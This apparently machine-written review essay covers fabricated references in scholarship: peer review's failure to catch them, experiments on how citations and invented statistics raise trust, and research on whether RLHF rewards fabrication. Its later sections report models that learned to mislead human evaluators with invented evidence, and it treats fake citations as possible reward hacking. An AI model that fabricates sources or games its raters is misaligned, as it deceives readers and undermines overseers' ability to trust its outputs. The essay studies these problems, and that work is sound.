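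Editors and experts on research integrity make the same mistake. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page includes a report on an editorial co-written by the editors of a higher education journal. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references pointed to non-existent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. In November 2026 the US National Academies had to delay a report urging journals to deal with flawed papers faster, after reporters at *Science* found sources in it that appeared to be fabricated (בליזובסקי, 2026, *האקדמיות בארה"ב*). According to a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), the report came out again after corrections.

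### Why the filters fail

Everyone who handles a manuscript can reasonably assume that someone else has checked the references. Co-authors rely on whoever compiled the list, reviewers assume that the authors have read what they cite, and editors ask reviewers for an opinion on the science. Production staff may format every reference without checking whether the work exists.

Reviewers are usually unpaid and concentrate on a paper's methods and argument. Topaz's group cites systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical articles. Many are as small as a wrong page number, which a reviewer might notice and let go, but so many errors would be unlikely to survive if reviewers routinely looked references up. Topaz told 林 that current review procedures were never designed to catch this kind of fabrication.

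This affects how to interpret the survival figures. Suppose a reviewer looks up none of a manuscript's references, one of which is invented, and recommends publication. The reviewer's hit rate is zero, even though they never judged whether the reference was real. Another reviewer might consider the same reference and wrongly decide that it is genuine. Only the second reviewer made an error of judgement, but the published record can't distinguish the two cases. The 85.3% therefore mostly measures how seldom people check, and can't be compared with the hit rates from experiments that told readers to look for fakes.

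A reviewer who knows the field well could still notice an invented reference without searching, for instance because they know the colleague it credits never worked on that subject, but this evidently doesn't happen often enough to keep inventions out. Topaz's group describes the ones they found as correctly formatted, specific to the topic and credited to real researchers, so few would have stood out. Articles with mostly invented references can get through too. Retraction Watch reported that a librarian, Waite, became suspicious of an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, searched for all 14 references and found that 12 did not exist. Any three of them would have included at least one invention, so it's very unlikely that anyone at the journal had looked up even three.

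An experiment could show whether reviewers miss invented references because they don't look them up or because they judge them poorly. Researchers would plant invented references in manuscripts, record which ones reviewers looked up, and compare how often reviewers caught the ones they had checked with how often they caught the rest. The manuscripts would also need to include obscure genuine references, to measure how often reviewers wrongly flag real ones.

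### What a spot check can catch

A reviewer with little time might look up a few references at random. If a list has *N* references, of which *k* are invented, and the reviewer checks *n*, the chance of finding at least one invention is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every reference the reviewer picks is real.

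If one reference in a list of 40 is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 5/40 chance of picking it, or 12.5%. If two are invented, the chance of missing both is (35/40) × (34/39), or about 76%, so the reviewer finds at least one about 24% of the time.

| References checked, out of 40 | One invented | Two invented | Five invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 24% | 51% |
| 10 | 25% | 44% | 78% |
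| 20 | 50% | 76% | 98% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These chances assume that a look-up always gives the right answer, which is optimistic for composite references and works in obscure journals.

Spot checks work well on manuscripts with many invented references. In the surgical paper, where 18 of the 30 references were invented, a check of five would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one. But nine in ten of the affected papers in Topaz's audit had only one or two, which a check of five usually misses. If 10% of manuscripts have exactly one invented reference among 40, passing a check of five lowers the chance that a manuscript contains one only from 10% to 8.9%.

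Suppose that one manuscript in 62 has a single invented reference, in line with *Nature*'s minimum for published work. An editor who checks five references in each of 1,000 manuscripts makes 5,000 look-ups and catches about two of the 16 affected manuscripts. Checking every reference would catch all 16 but take 40,000 look-ups, so several publishers are turning to software.

Reviewers could improve on these odds by choosing which references to check. They could look up the references that support the main claims, since an invention there does the most damage, and any work they would expect to know but don't recognise. Looking for unfamiliar authors would work less well, because many invented references credit prominent researchers.

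### How many planted errors reviewers find

Experiments from before ChatGPT give a baseline for how often reviewers catch errors they can find by reading. In each, researchers planted errors in a manuscript, sent it to a journal's reviewers and counted how many the reviewers reported.

In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) made up a trial of propranolol for migraine and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in the manuscript. They sent it to all the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review. On average, these reviewers found about a third of the major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Of the 199 who made a recommendation, 117 recommended rejection, 67 revision and 15 acceptance. Those who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for those who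 recommended acceptance.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) got a slightly lower figure in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*. They took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two. Hiding the authors' identities from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, did not raise that number.

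In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training, and gave them three papers with nine major errors each. Training made little difference to how many errors they found. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two.

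| Study | Reviewers | Major errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 | 9 per paper | 29%–33% |

A single reviewer found between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. Three reviewers who each found 30% independently would together find 66%, but real reviewers would probably find fewer because they tend to notice the same obvious errors. The percentages measure only how many of the errors reviewers found, since the researchers did not report how often reviewers criticised something that was correct.

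The planted errors were mostly faults of method, analysis and reporting, which reviewers are supposed to look for. Reviewers could have found them by reading closely, but they still didn't mention most of them. An invented reference can look flawless, so a reviewer who only reads will probably catch it less often than these reviewers caught the planted errors. Looking the reference up is much easier than judging a trial's method, and usually takes a minute or two.

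## What makes readers believe invented evidence?

Readers who don't look up a reference have to judge a claim by what is on the page. Researchers have tested whether features such as citations, statistics, detail and a confident tone make a claim more believable. Most of these experiments used chatbot answers instead of scientific papers, and they measured trust or changes of opinion. They help explain why people believe unsupported claims, but they don't measure how often readers mistake fabricated evidence for real research.

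### Citations that support nothing

Two experiments in March 2024 tested whether citations make people trust a chatbot's answer even when the citations don't support it. The larger one, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), used Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Li and Aral randomly assigned 4,927 US adults to several groups, including one that saw the answers with links to sources and one that saw the same answers without links. Participants rated each answer on a 7-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness.

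Links raised the average rating only slightly, by 0.091 points, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people among the groups, a difference that large appeared only 3% of the time, so the effect is probably real.

For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral also made a version of the answer with one bad link. The link was broken in five of these and led to an irrelevant page in two. Participants in the links group saw the bad version for three of the seven questions, chosen at random. They rated these answers 0.021 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust whether or not they are valid. However, the margin of error allows for a drop of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what the links had added, and the experiment never tested an answer in which every link was bad.

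Participants don't seem to have noticed the bad links. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer than people who saw none, but they spent no more time on answers with a bad link than on the others. Those who saw a bad link in their first answer didn't trust the later answers any less.

The remaining two questions had no bad version because Google's own answers already contained errors. The answer about fighting inflation included policies for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article on deflation. A reader could have caught this without clicking anything. Yet inflation was one of only three topics on which links clearly increased trust.

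In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 participants ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the participant, every answer came with zero, one or five citations. These appeared only as small numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see its web address. Some participants got the top Google results for the answer, while others got addresses picked at random from searches for other people's questions.

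Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. One citation raised trust as much as five. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and 58% of the people who saw citations never checked one. Checking meant only looking at the citation's address, so the share who opened a source and read it was probably lower.

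Random citations looked exactly like relevant ones until a participant checked them, so the lower trust in them must have come from the minority who checked, or from chance. People who found one irrelevant address may have distrusted later answers without checking again. Chance is also a serious possibility, because the analysis seems to have treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences between groups look more reliable than they are.

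Differences in design may explain why Ding and colleagues found that the relevance of citations affected trust, while Li and Aral found no effect of whether links were valid. In Ding's experiment, participants in the random group saw only random citations and could expose one by moving the mouse. Participants in Li and Aral's experiment saw one broken link in each of three answers, and had to click it to learn that it was broken. Ding's participants also chose their own questions, so they probably knew something about many of the topics. More importantly, both experiments show that a citation can raise trust among readers who don't know whether it supports the claim.

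Participants also gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trusting people means not monitoring them, as when a car owner leaves a mechanic to work unsupervised. On this view, people check because they already distrust the answer. But participants rated the answers after they had the chance to check, so finding an irrelevant address could have caused the distrust. An answer that seemed odd could also have led people both to check it and to rate it lower.

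When participants had checked an answer's random citations, they rated it 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citation. Checking may have removed any extra trust the citations had added, or the people who checked may have been sceptical from the start. These ratings can't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign who checks the citations.

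Citations had a similar effect before chatbots. In *The citation effect* (2017), the psychologists Putnam and Phelps reported six experiments in which people judged true and false trivia claims, some with a citation in the text. Across the six, citations made people slightly more likely to believe a claim, by 0.13 standard deviations. That is close to Li and Aral's result, so the small effect of links doesn't seem to be specific to AI.

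None of these experiments tested composite references, which might be more convincing than a bare number or a web link because they contain real names.

### Invented statistics

Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, tested whether invented statistics make a chatbot more persuasive. They recruited 33 people and chose topics on which few people have fixed views, such as space tourism and imports of prescription drugs. Each person took part in six rounds on different topics and rated their agreement with a statement on a 7-point scale before and after each round.

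In two rounds, participants read a short argument by a person or by GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. In the other four, they debated GPT-4o-mini, which argued against their view. One was a plain debate. In another, the model could invent statistics and sources, and in a third it tailored its arguments to the participant's age, job and personality. The fourth combined invented statistics with tailoring, and three copies of the model discussed each reply before sending it.

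In one combined debate, a teacher opposed the moderation of social media. One copy of the model suggested that she valued diverse perspectives and might fear censorship. A second supplied a survey by a "Digital Safety Institute", and the third told her that a study had found 62% of users believe moderation leads to healthier discussion.

| Round | Average shift towards the argument | Share who shifted towards it |
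|---|---|---|
| Text by a person | 0.83 | 32.1% |
| Text by the model | 0.72 | 45.9% |
| Plain debate | 0.78 | 42.7% |
| Debate with invented statistics | 0.82 | 43.5% |
| Debate with tailored arguments | 0.48 | 34.0% |
| Debate with both | 1.15 | 51.0% |

Timm and colleagues emphasise that the combined debate shifted 51% of participants, compared with 32% for the human-written text. But those two rounds differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show what the statistics contributed. The plain debate and the one with invented statistics are a much closer match, and their results differed by only 0.8 percentage points, which is less than one participant in 33.

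The margins of error are also very wide, at about 17 percentage points either way for the shares and almost half a point for the average shifts. Even the gap between the combined debate and the plain one could be due to chance. A study with separate groups would need about 560 people in each to detect a gap of that size reliably. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether invented statistics persuade people.

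Timm and colleagues suggest that the statistics did little on their own because the model often chose the wrong ones. In one debate, it tried to win over a supporter of climate regulation with figures on what the rules would cost companies. The combined debate may have done better because the model chose statistics to suit the listener, but the discussion among the three copies could also explain the result. The experiment had no debate in which the model used only genuine statistics, and the plain debates may also have contained facts and figures. Timm and colleagues also did not measure whether participants suspected the numbers were false.

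Li and Aral's experiment contains a larger test of an invented statistic, although they didn't present it as one. Under each answer, some participants saw a randomly generated percentage, presented as the share of users who had found AI-written information on the topic helpful. Participants trusted an answer 0.21 points less when the percentage was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%, a difference about ten times the estimated effect of a bad link. A made-up number can affect trust, at least when it seems to report other people's opinions.

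In *The levers of political persuasion* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Models were more persuasive when they packed their arguments with factual claims. The team also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

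This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that has to make many factual claims may run out of facts it knows well and start inventing others, while readers are persuaded by the number of claims. Either way, the most persuasive conversations would tend to contain more false claims.

### Detail and confidence

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the detail and confidence of AI responses separately. Their 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions, read an AI response to each, and then judged again on a scale from 0 to 100. Low-detail responses had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while high-detail responses had at least two of each. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

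More detail moved people's beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position. (The paper gives an average shift of 11.6 points for both high and low detail, but this must be a mistake, since the averages for the other conditions imply about 14.7 for high detail.) A neutral tone was the most persuasive, with an average shift of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for an emphatic tone and 10.6 for a hedged one. Only the neutral tone made people clearly more likely to switch sides than the hedged tone.

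Models tend to use the neutral tone by default. Wu and colleagues noticed that the model they used didn't hedge unless they told it to. An invented reference in a chatbot's answer will therefore often come in the tone that convinced readers most in their experiment.

However, Wu and colleagues didn't test invented detail. Every AI response to a factual claim was correct, and the opinions had no correct answer. Participants didn't know that the AI was always right, so many would probably have responded similarly to plausible false details, but that is an inference. Citations, facts and statistics also increased together, so the results can't show which mattered. Danry and colleagues, whom Wu and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence on false content. In their experiment, misleading AI explanations changed people's beliefs more than accurate ones did.

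An argument with less detail can be just as persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI talk with people and argue against a conspiracy theory they believed. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told the AI to keep its replies short, the conversations had half as many words and a third fewer factual claims, and belief fell by 13.8 points. When they told it to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

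People in that experiment needed some relevant evidence, but extra evidence didn't seem to help. This may be because the AI was answering the reasons each person had given for their belief, and a few relevant facts were enough. The short replies also contained more claims per word, so the result doesn't contradict Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about arguments packed with facts.

Detail can even make a text look suspicious. The many numbers in GPT-5.5's abstracts may have had this effect on the urologists in Hack and colleagues' study, though the urologists still found the abstracts credible.

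### Why these features work

A citation may increase trust because it shows that someone could check the claim. A human writer who invents a source risks being exposed by anyone who looks it up, so readers can reasonably take a citation as a sign of honesty without following it. This would explain why Ding's participants trusted cited answers more but rarely looked at the citations.

Ding and colleagues also offer another explanation, social proof, which is the tendency to believe a claim more readily when others seem to endorse it. If readers treat each citation as an endorsement, five should be more convincing than one. Ding and colleagues found no difference between one and five, which fits the first explanation better, since a single citation makes a claim checkable. But this evidence is weak, because an experiment of this size could have missed a modest difference, and readers may feel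 that one endorsement is enough.

Readers may take specific detail as a sign of knowledge. Someone who says that 31 of 212 patients had a complication has usually counted them, while someone who is guessing is usually vaguer. Wu's and Costello's results fit this explanation, as does an experiment in which an AI gave people wrong answers either with or without an argument.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then gave them advice on five. In the third of four experiments, the last piece of advice was always wrong and concerned the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Some students could discuss this question with an AI that argued for the wrong answer, while others saw only a message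 stating that answer. The AI persuaded 42% of students to abandon their correct answer, compared with 17% for the message.

Because the AI had to defend a false answer, a good part of that 25-point gap probably came from bad arguments that sounded knowledgeable. Conversation may also have contributed, since the AI could reply to objections and keep pressing. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success across the experiments. But results from Costello and colleagues suggest that conversation isn't essential. In one experiment, a single tailored message reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation.

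Familiar names and formats may also make readers believe invented evidence. An invented reference often credits a prominent researcher and follows a journal's usual style, and a reader who recognises the name may feel they recognise the paper. Names can also expose a text as AI-generated, as when one neurologist in Abani and colleagues' study identified a ChatGPT text by its generic surnames.

The experiments on trust give better evidence that readers respond to a citation's format than that they respond to the names in it. Ding's participants saw only a number unless they checked, so a citation could raise trust without any author, journal or website to recognise. Li and Aral found that links added more trust among people without a college degree and people who didn't work in technology. Perhaps these readers relied more on format because they found the content harder to judge. Neither experiment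 varied how famous the cited source was. A direct test would show readers the same invented title under well-known, little-known and invented authors' names, along with genuine references by the real authors.

Some psychologists argue that people believe what they read by default and reject it only with extra effort. Jones and colleagues' results partly support this. People's trust in the AI started high and fell only when they learned that it had been wrong, although the researchers had expected people to distrust it until it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, the AI was as likely to be wrong as right. On the first question, before it had a track record, 74% of the people who disagreed with the AI came to agree with it, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser under the same conditions.

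But people don't accept everything. When the AI only stated an answer, most students who disagreed kept their own. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, participants' share of correct judgements rose only from 63% to 80%, even though they earned a bonus for accuracy and the AI was always right about the factual claims. People with strong opinions changed their views less than others. Readers seem to accept claims that come with plausible reasons by default, unless they already hold a firm view.

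Knowing something about the subject also gives some protection. On questions that Jones's students had answered confidently, in conversations where they didn't find out the correct answers, the AI won 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Each student met an AI that was either always right or always wrong at this stage, so growing trust or suspicion may explain part of the gap. In another of the experiments, on questions where students were unsure, the AI was as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. This puts people reading about an unfamiliar field at a disadvantage, because they have little knowledge to check a claim against and so have more reason to rely on its citations.

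Arguing convincingly for something false may also be harder for people than for AI. Human advisers in the fourth experiment succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the correct answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. They did worst, at 26%, when arguing for a wrong answer they had rejected themselves. The AI's success rate fell less, from 78% to 63%, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. If it is real, readers who have learned to notice when a person is bluffing will find fewer signs of bluffing in a model's writing.

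### Believing evidence is usually sensible

Being influenced by evidence doesn't make readers foolish. A reader who ignored facts and citations would be harder to fool with invented evidence, but also much harder to correct. Costello and colleagues' participants believed conspiracy theories, many of which the available evidence clearly contradicts, and relevant facts made them less confident. Telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds, or presenting the conversation as a debate, made no detectable difference. People who distrusted AI still changed their beliefs substantially, so they weren't simply deferring to a machine.

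Most participants probably didn't check the AI's facts during the conversation. They responded to evidence that looked relevant and well reasoned, and invented evidence can look that way too. Costello and colleagues didn't test invented facts, so their results can't show whether people would have responded as strongly to those.

How much a citation should raise a reader's confidence in a claim depends on how often false claims have citations. Suppose that 90% of true claims have a citation but only 30% of false claims do, because inventing sources takes effort and is risky. A reader who thought a claim equally likely to be true or false should become 75% confident in it after seeing a citation. If a language model supplies citations for 90% of false claims as well, an unchecked citation is no evidence, and the reader's confidence should stay at 50%. A reader who kept trusting citations out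 of habit, which was reasonable before, would now be too confident.

People can change such habits if they find out when they were wrong. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Among them, an AI that had been right four times persuaded 67% on the last question, while one that had been wrong four times persuaded only 21%. Among students who never learned the answers, the AI that had been right persuaded 38% and the one that had been wrong persuaded 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

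In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the AI that was always wrong as incorrect more often than the one that was always right, but they followed the wrong AI's advice just as much. Readers of research papers are usually in the same position, because nobody tells them afterwards which references were invented.

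## Does training models on human approval make fabrication harder to catch?

Training models on human approval may make fabrication harder to catch, but nobody has tested this directly. Developers train most chatbots partly on people's approval, and a rater who doesn't check sources will approve of an invented source as readily as a real one. In one experiment, this kind of training made small models' wrong answers more convincing, although critics have found serious problems with the set-up. A later study found that trained models gave invented references far more often than untrained ones, but most of the increase appeared before the stage that uses preferences.

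### How approval could reward an invented source

A model fresh from its initial training can already produce references to works that don't exist, because it only predicts plausible text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next, and has three steps:

1. People read the model's answers and rate them, or choose the better of two.
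2. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements. In a common version it gives each answer a score, *r*, and predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read.

The reward model can learn only from what influenced the raters. Suppose two answers are identical except that one cites a real paper and the other an invented one. Raters who don't look up the papers will like both answers equally, so the training won't favour the real paper. If the same raters prefer an answer with a source to one that admits to having none, the training will reward the model for inventing a source when it has none.

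Occasional checks may not be enough to prevent this. Let *g* be the amount a citation adds to an answer's score when the rater accepts it, *L* the amount an invented citation costs when the rater discovers it, and *q* the share of citations that raters check. Compared with citing nothing, an invented citation raises the average score whenever

(1 − *q*)*g* > *qL*

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked at least one citation in 9.8% of the answers that included citations. If raters caught fabrications at that rate, the penalty for a caught fabrication would have to be more than nine times the gain from an uncaught one before fabrication stopped raising the model's average score. Raters who are paid to judge answers may check more often. A model can learn to fabricate without planning to, because training strengthens whatever tends to score well.

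Researchers call the general problem reward hacking, where a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that the reward model may not match what people approve of, and that people who have only a few minutes to judge an answer may approve of one that is incorrect. People will notice bad answers if the model exploits only flaws in the reward model, but not if it exploits their own errors of judgment.

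### Do people prefer answers with more citations?

For seven weeks in spring 2025, visitors to a public website asked questions of two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 of these votes and found that answers with more citations tended to win, as did longer ones.

For roughly 800 conversations, the team also used a language model to compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. Citations that supported the claim helped an answer win (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant ones helped almost as much (0.27). In either case, an answer one unit higher on the study's standardised scale would beat an otherwise equal answer about 57% of the time. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

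These are correlations, so the answers with many citations may have been better in ways the team didn't measure. The irrelevant citations also led to real pages. But a voter who can't tell a supporting page from an irrelevant one hasn't read either carefully, and probably wouldn't notice an invented source.

Researchers seem harder to impress. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers on chatbots' answers to scientific questions. Both chatbots in each comparison worked from the same retrieved papers, so if one cited more, it was not simply because it had more sources.

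Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, controlling for the length and content of the answers. The voters had access to the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while an answer whose sources were one standard deviation more varied was 1.8 points more likely to win. A separate set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level judges showed the same pattern. By contrast, *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that voters on its platform consistently preferred literature reviews with more citations. That preference may be reasonable, since a literature review needs many sources.

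Approval training may therefore encourage models to pad answers with citations if the raters are ordinary users, and discourage it if they are researchers who can open the sources. Developers also use language models instead of human raters. Hou and colleagues tested four of these models, none of which could look anything up. They had no shared preference for more citations, and one strongly preferred fewer. But all four favoured varied sources more than people did, and a model that can't look up sources will give invented ones the same credit for variety.

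### A test with wrong answers

Wen and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known correct answers, so they could compare what people approved of with what was right.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team first fine-tuned each model on human-written examples, then applied RLHF.

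The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to mimic their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

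Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then judged the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. The freelancers had 3 minutes for each answer and could see the passage. The students had 10 minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The team sampled 250 questions for each task.

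| Reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | All judgements wrong, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After RLHF, the models' answers were hardly more often correct, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. The evaluators' overall error rate also rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, so they probably became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just readier to accept answers. Greater readiness alone would have led them to reject fewer correct answers, offsetting some of the extra mistakes about wrong ones. They spent about as long on each answer as before, and between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting,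 made more errors after RLHF.

All these figures count wrong answers, not fabricated evidence. Wen and colleagues read the arguments and the evaluators' comments to find out why evaluators were persuaded, but didn't count how often each cause occurred. Models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators found the later ones more convincing. In one example about open-access journals, the model defended a wrong answer with invented figures for the economic benefits of open access, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason for agreeing.

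The models also chose real but misleading quotations, contradicted themselves less and made subtler reasoning errors. Any of these could account for much of the increase. People also accepted more wrong programs, where there was no evidence to invent, partly because the code had become harder to read.

The time limits probably also mattered. Three minutes is too short to read a passage of several thousand words, although an evaluator could have searched it for a suspicious quotation. Someone with an hour might have caught many more errors.

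### The dispute over the set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found problems that the original paper doesn't mention. During RLHF for the reading task, the reward models weren't given the passage, so they could not check whether an argument was true and could score only how convincing it sounded.

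The language model was given only about the first 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Because it had no way to find the right answer, it could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively.

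They then repeated the version with Chatbot Arena votes under better conditions. Both models received the full passage, and the language model was a newer one that could process longer texts and gave its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

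Wen's team replied that they had designed the flaws in the reward models on purpose. Real raters can't check a long article in the time they have, so the team imitated them with a reward model that never sees the article. The team also argued that developers with little computing power often shorten texts, and said that the team itself had never instructed the models to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception.

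The critics have the stronger case that this wasn't a standard form of RLHF, since a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the passage from both models. But their re-run doesn't settle whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch, because they tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Accuracy could rise to 72% while the 28% of answers that were still wrong became more convincing, and only human judges could show whether that happened. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They question only whether this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

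The flawed set-up does resemble a common situation, in which a chatbot without web search cites an obscure paper it can't look up and a hurried rater doesn't check it. The experiment's results may therefore apply more to references produced from memory than to answers from a model that can read its sources.

### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026), Naboulsi tested the idea on references. Naboulsi registered the study's predictions and methods before asking models 900 questions in law, medicine and other academic fields. A third of the questions concerned well-known works or court cases, a third real but rarely cited ones, and a third things that don't exist, so that any reference would be invented.

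Three openly available models, each saved at four stages of training, answered every question. Comparing the stages made it possible to see when fabrication increased. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one invented reference.

| Stage of training | Odds of a fabricated answer, relative to the base model | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (initial training only) | 1 | 0.09–0.26 |
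| Fine-tuned on example answers | 10.0 | 0.76–0.91 |
| Trained on preferences between answers | 17.1 | 1.33–1.39 |
| Final release | 17.0 | 1.31–1.41 |

On the obscure questions, the share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage of training. Base models rarely cite anything, and one gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, so their low share doesn't show that they are careful.

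Most of the increase came from fine-tuning on examples, which teaches a model to imitate answers and involves no ratings. This fits poorly with the theory that approval causes the problem. Training on preferences came next and added less. It did raise the average number of citations per answer from about 0.85 to 1.36, as one would expect if the preferences favoured cited answers, and more citations give an answer more chances to include an invented one.

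Naboulsi had predicted, more specifically, that reward hacking would make fabrication rise fastest on the obscure questions. If ignorance were the only cause, a model should treat obscure and unanswerable questions alike, because it is unlikely to know the right reference for either. The results did not support this prediction. The odds of fabrication on obscure questions rose 1.09 times as fast per stage as on questions about well-known works, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.21. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so Naboulsi added three more models, which raised the chance to 83%. The estimate then fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to the predicted direction.

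This null result is weak evidence against reward hacking because the theory doesn't clearly predict a difference between obscure and unanswerable questions. Raters who don't check references would approve of an invented one in either case.

The second experiment changed only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked for at least two academic citations, the share of fabricated answers from models trained beyond the base stage rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. Among the original base models it fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because they mostly stopped citing anything. In a base model added later, it rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Asking the trained models for a long answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length isn't the main explanation for their increase.

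Naboulsi acknowledges that instruction-following could explain the difference between base and trained models. A model trained to follow instructions will supply two references when someone asks for two, whether or not it can produce real ones. The request also made the models cite more, and much of the difference disappeared after adjusting for the number of citations.

Another experiment was meant to show that a careless judge would reward this behaviour. A simple program that used only surface features, such as the number and format of citations, chose the final model's answer over the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that fell to 52%, close to chance, so the program was responding to the number of citations rather than to convincing detail. It also seems to have been trained on differences between base and trained models' answers in other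 model families, with no human votes, so the result shows that trained models cite more but not that people reward them for it.

In the remaining experiment, Naboulsi trained a classifier on the internal activity of an eight-billion-parameter model as it processed true and false general statements. The classifier couldn't tell invented references from real ones (an AUC of 0.43), while one trained on references did much better on new questions (0.89). Wen and colleagues saw a similar failure with a method that almost perfectly detected faulty programs in a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on errors that arose through RLHF. A detector may therefore need training on the particular kind of falsehood it has to catch, and its success doesn't show that a model knows a reference is fake.

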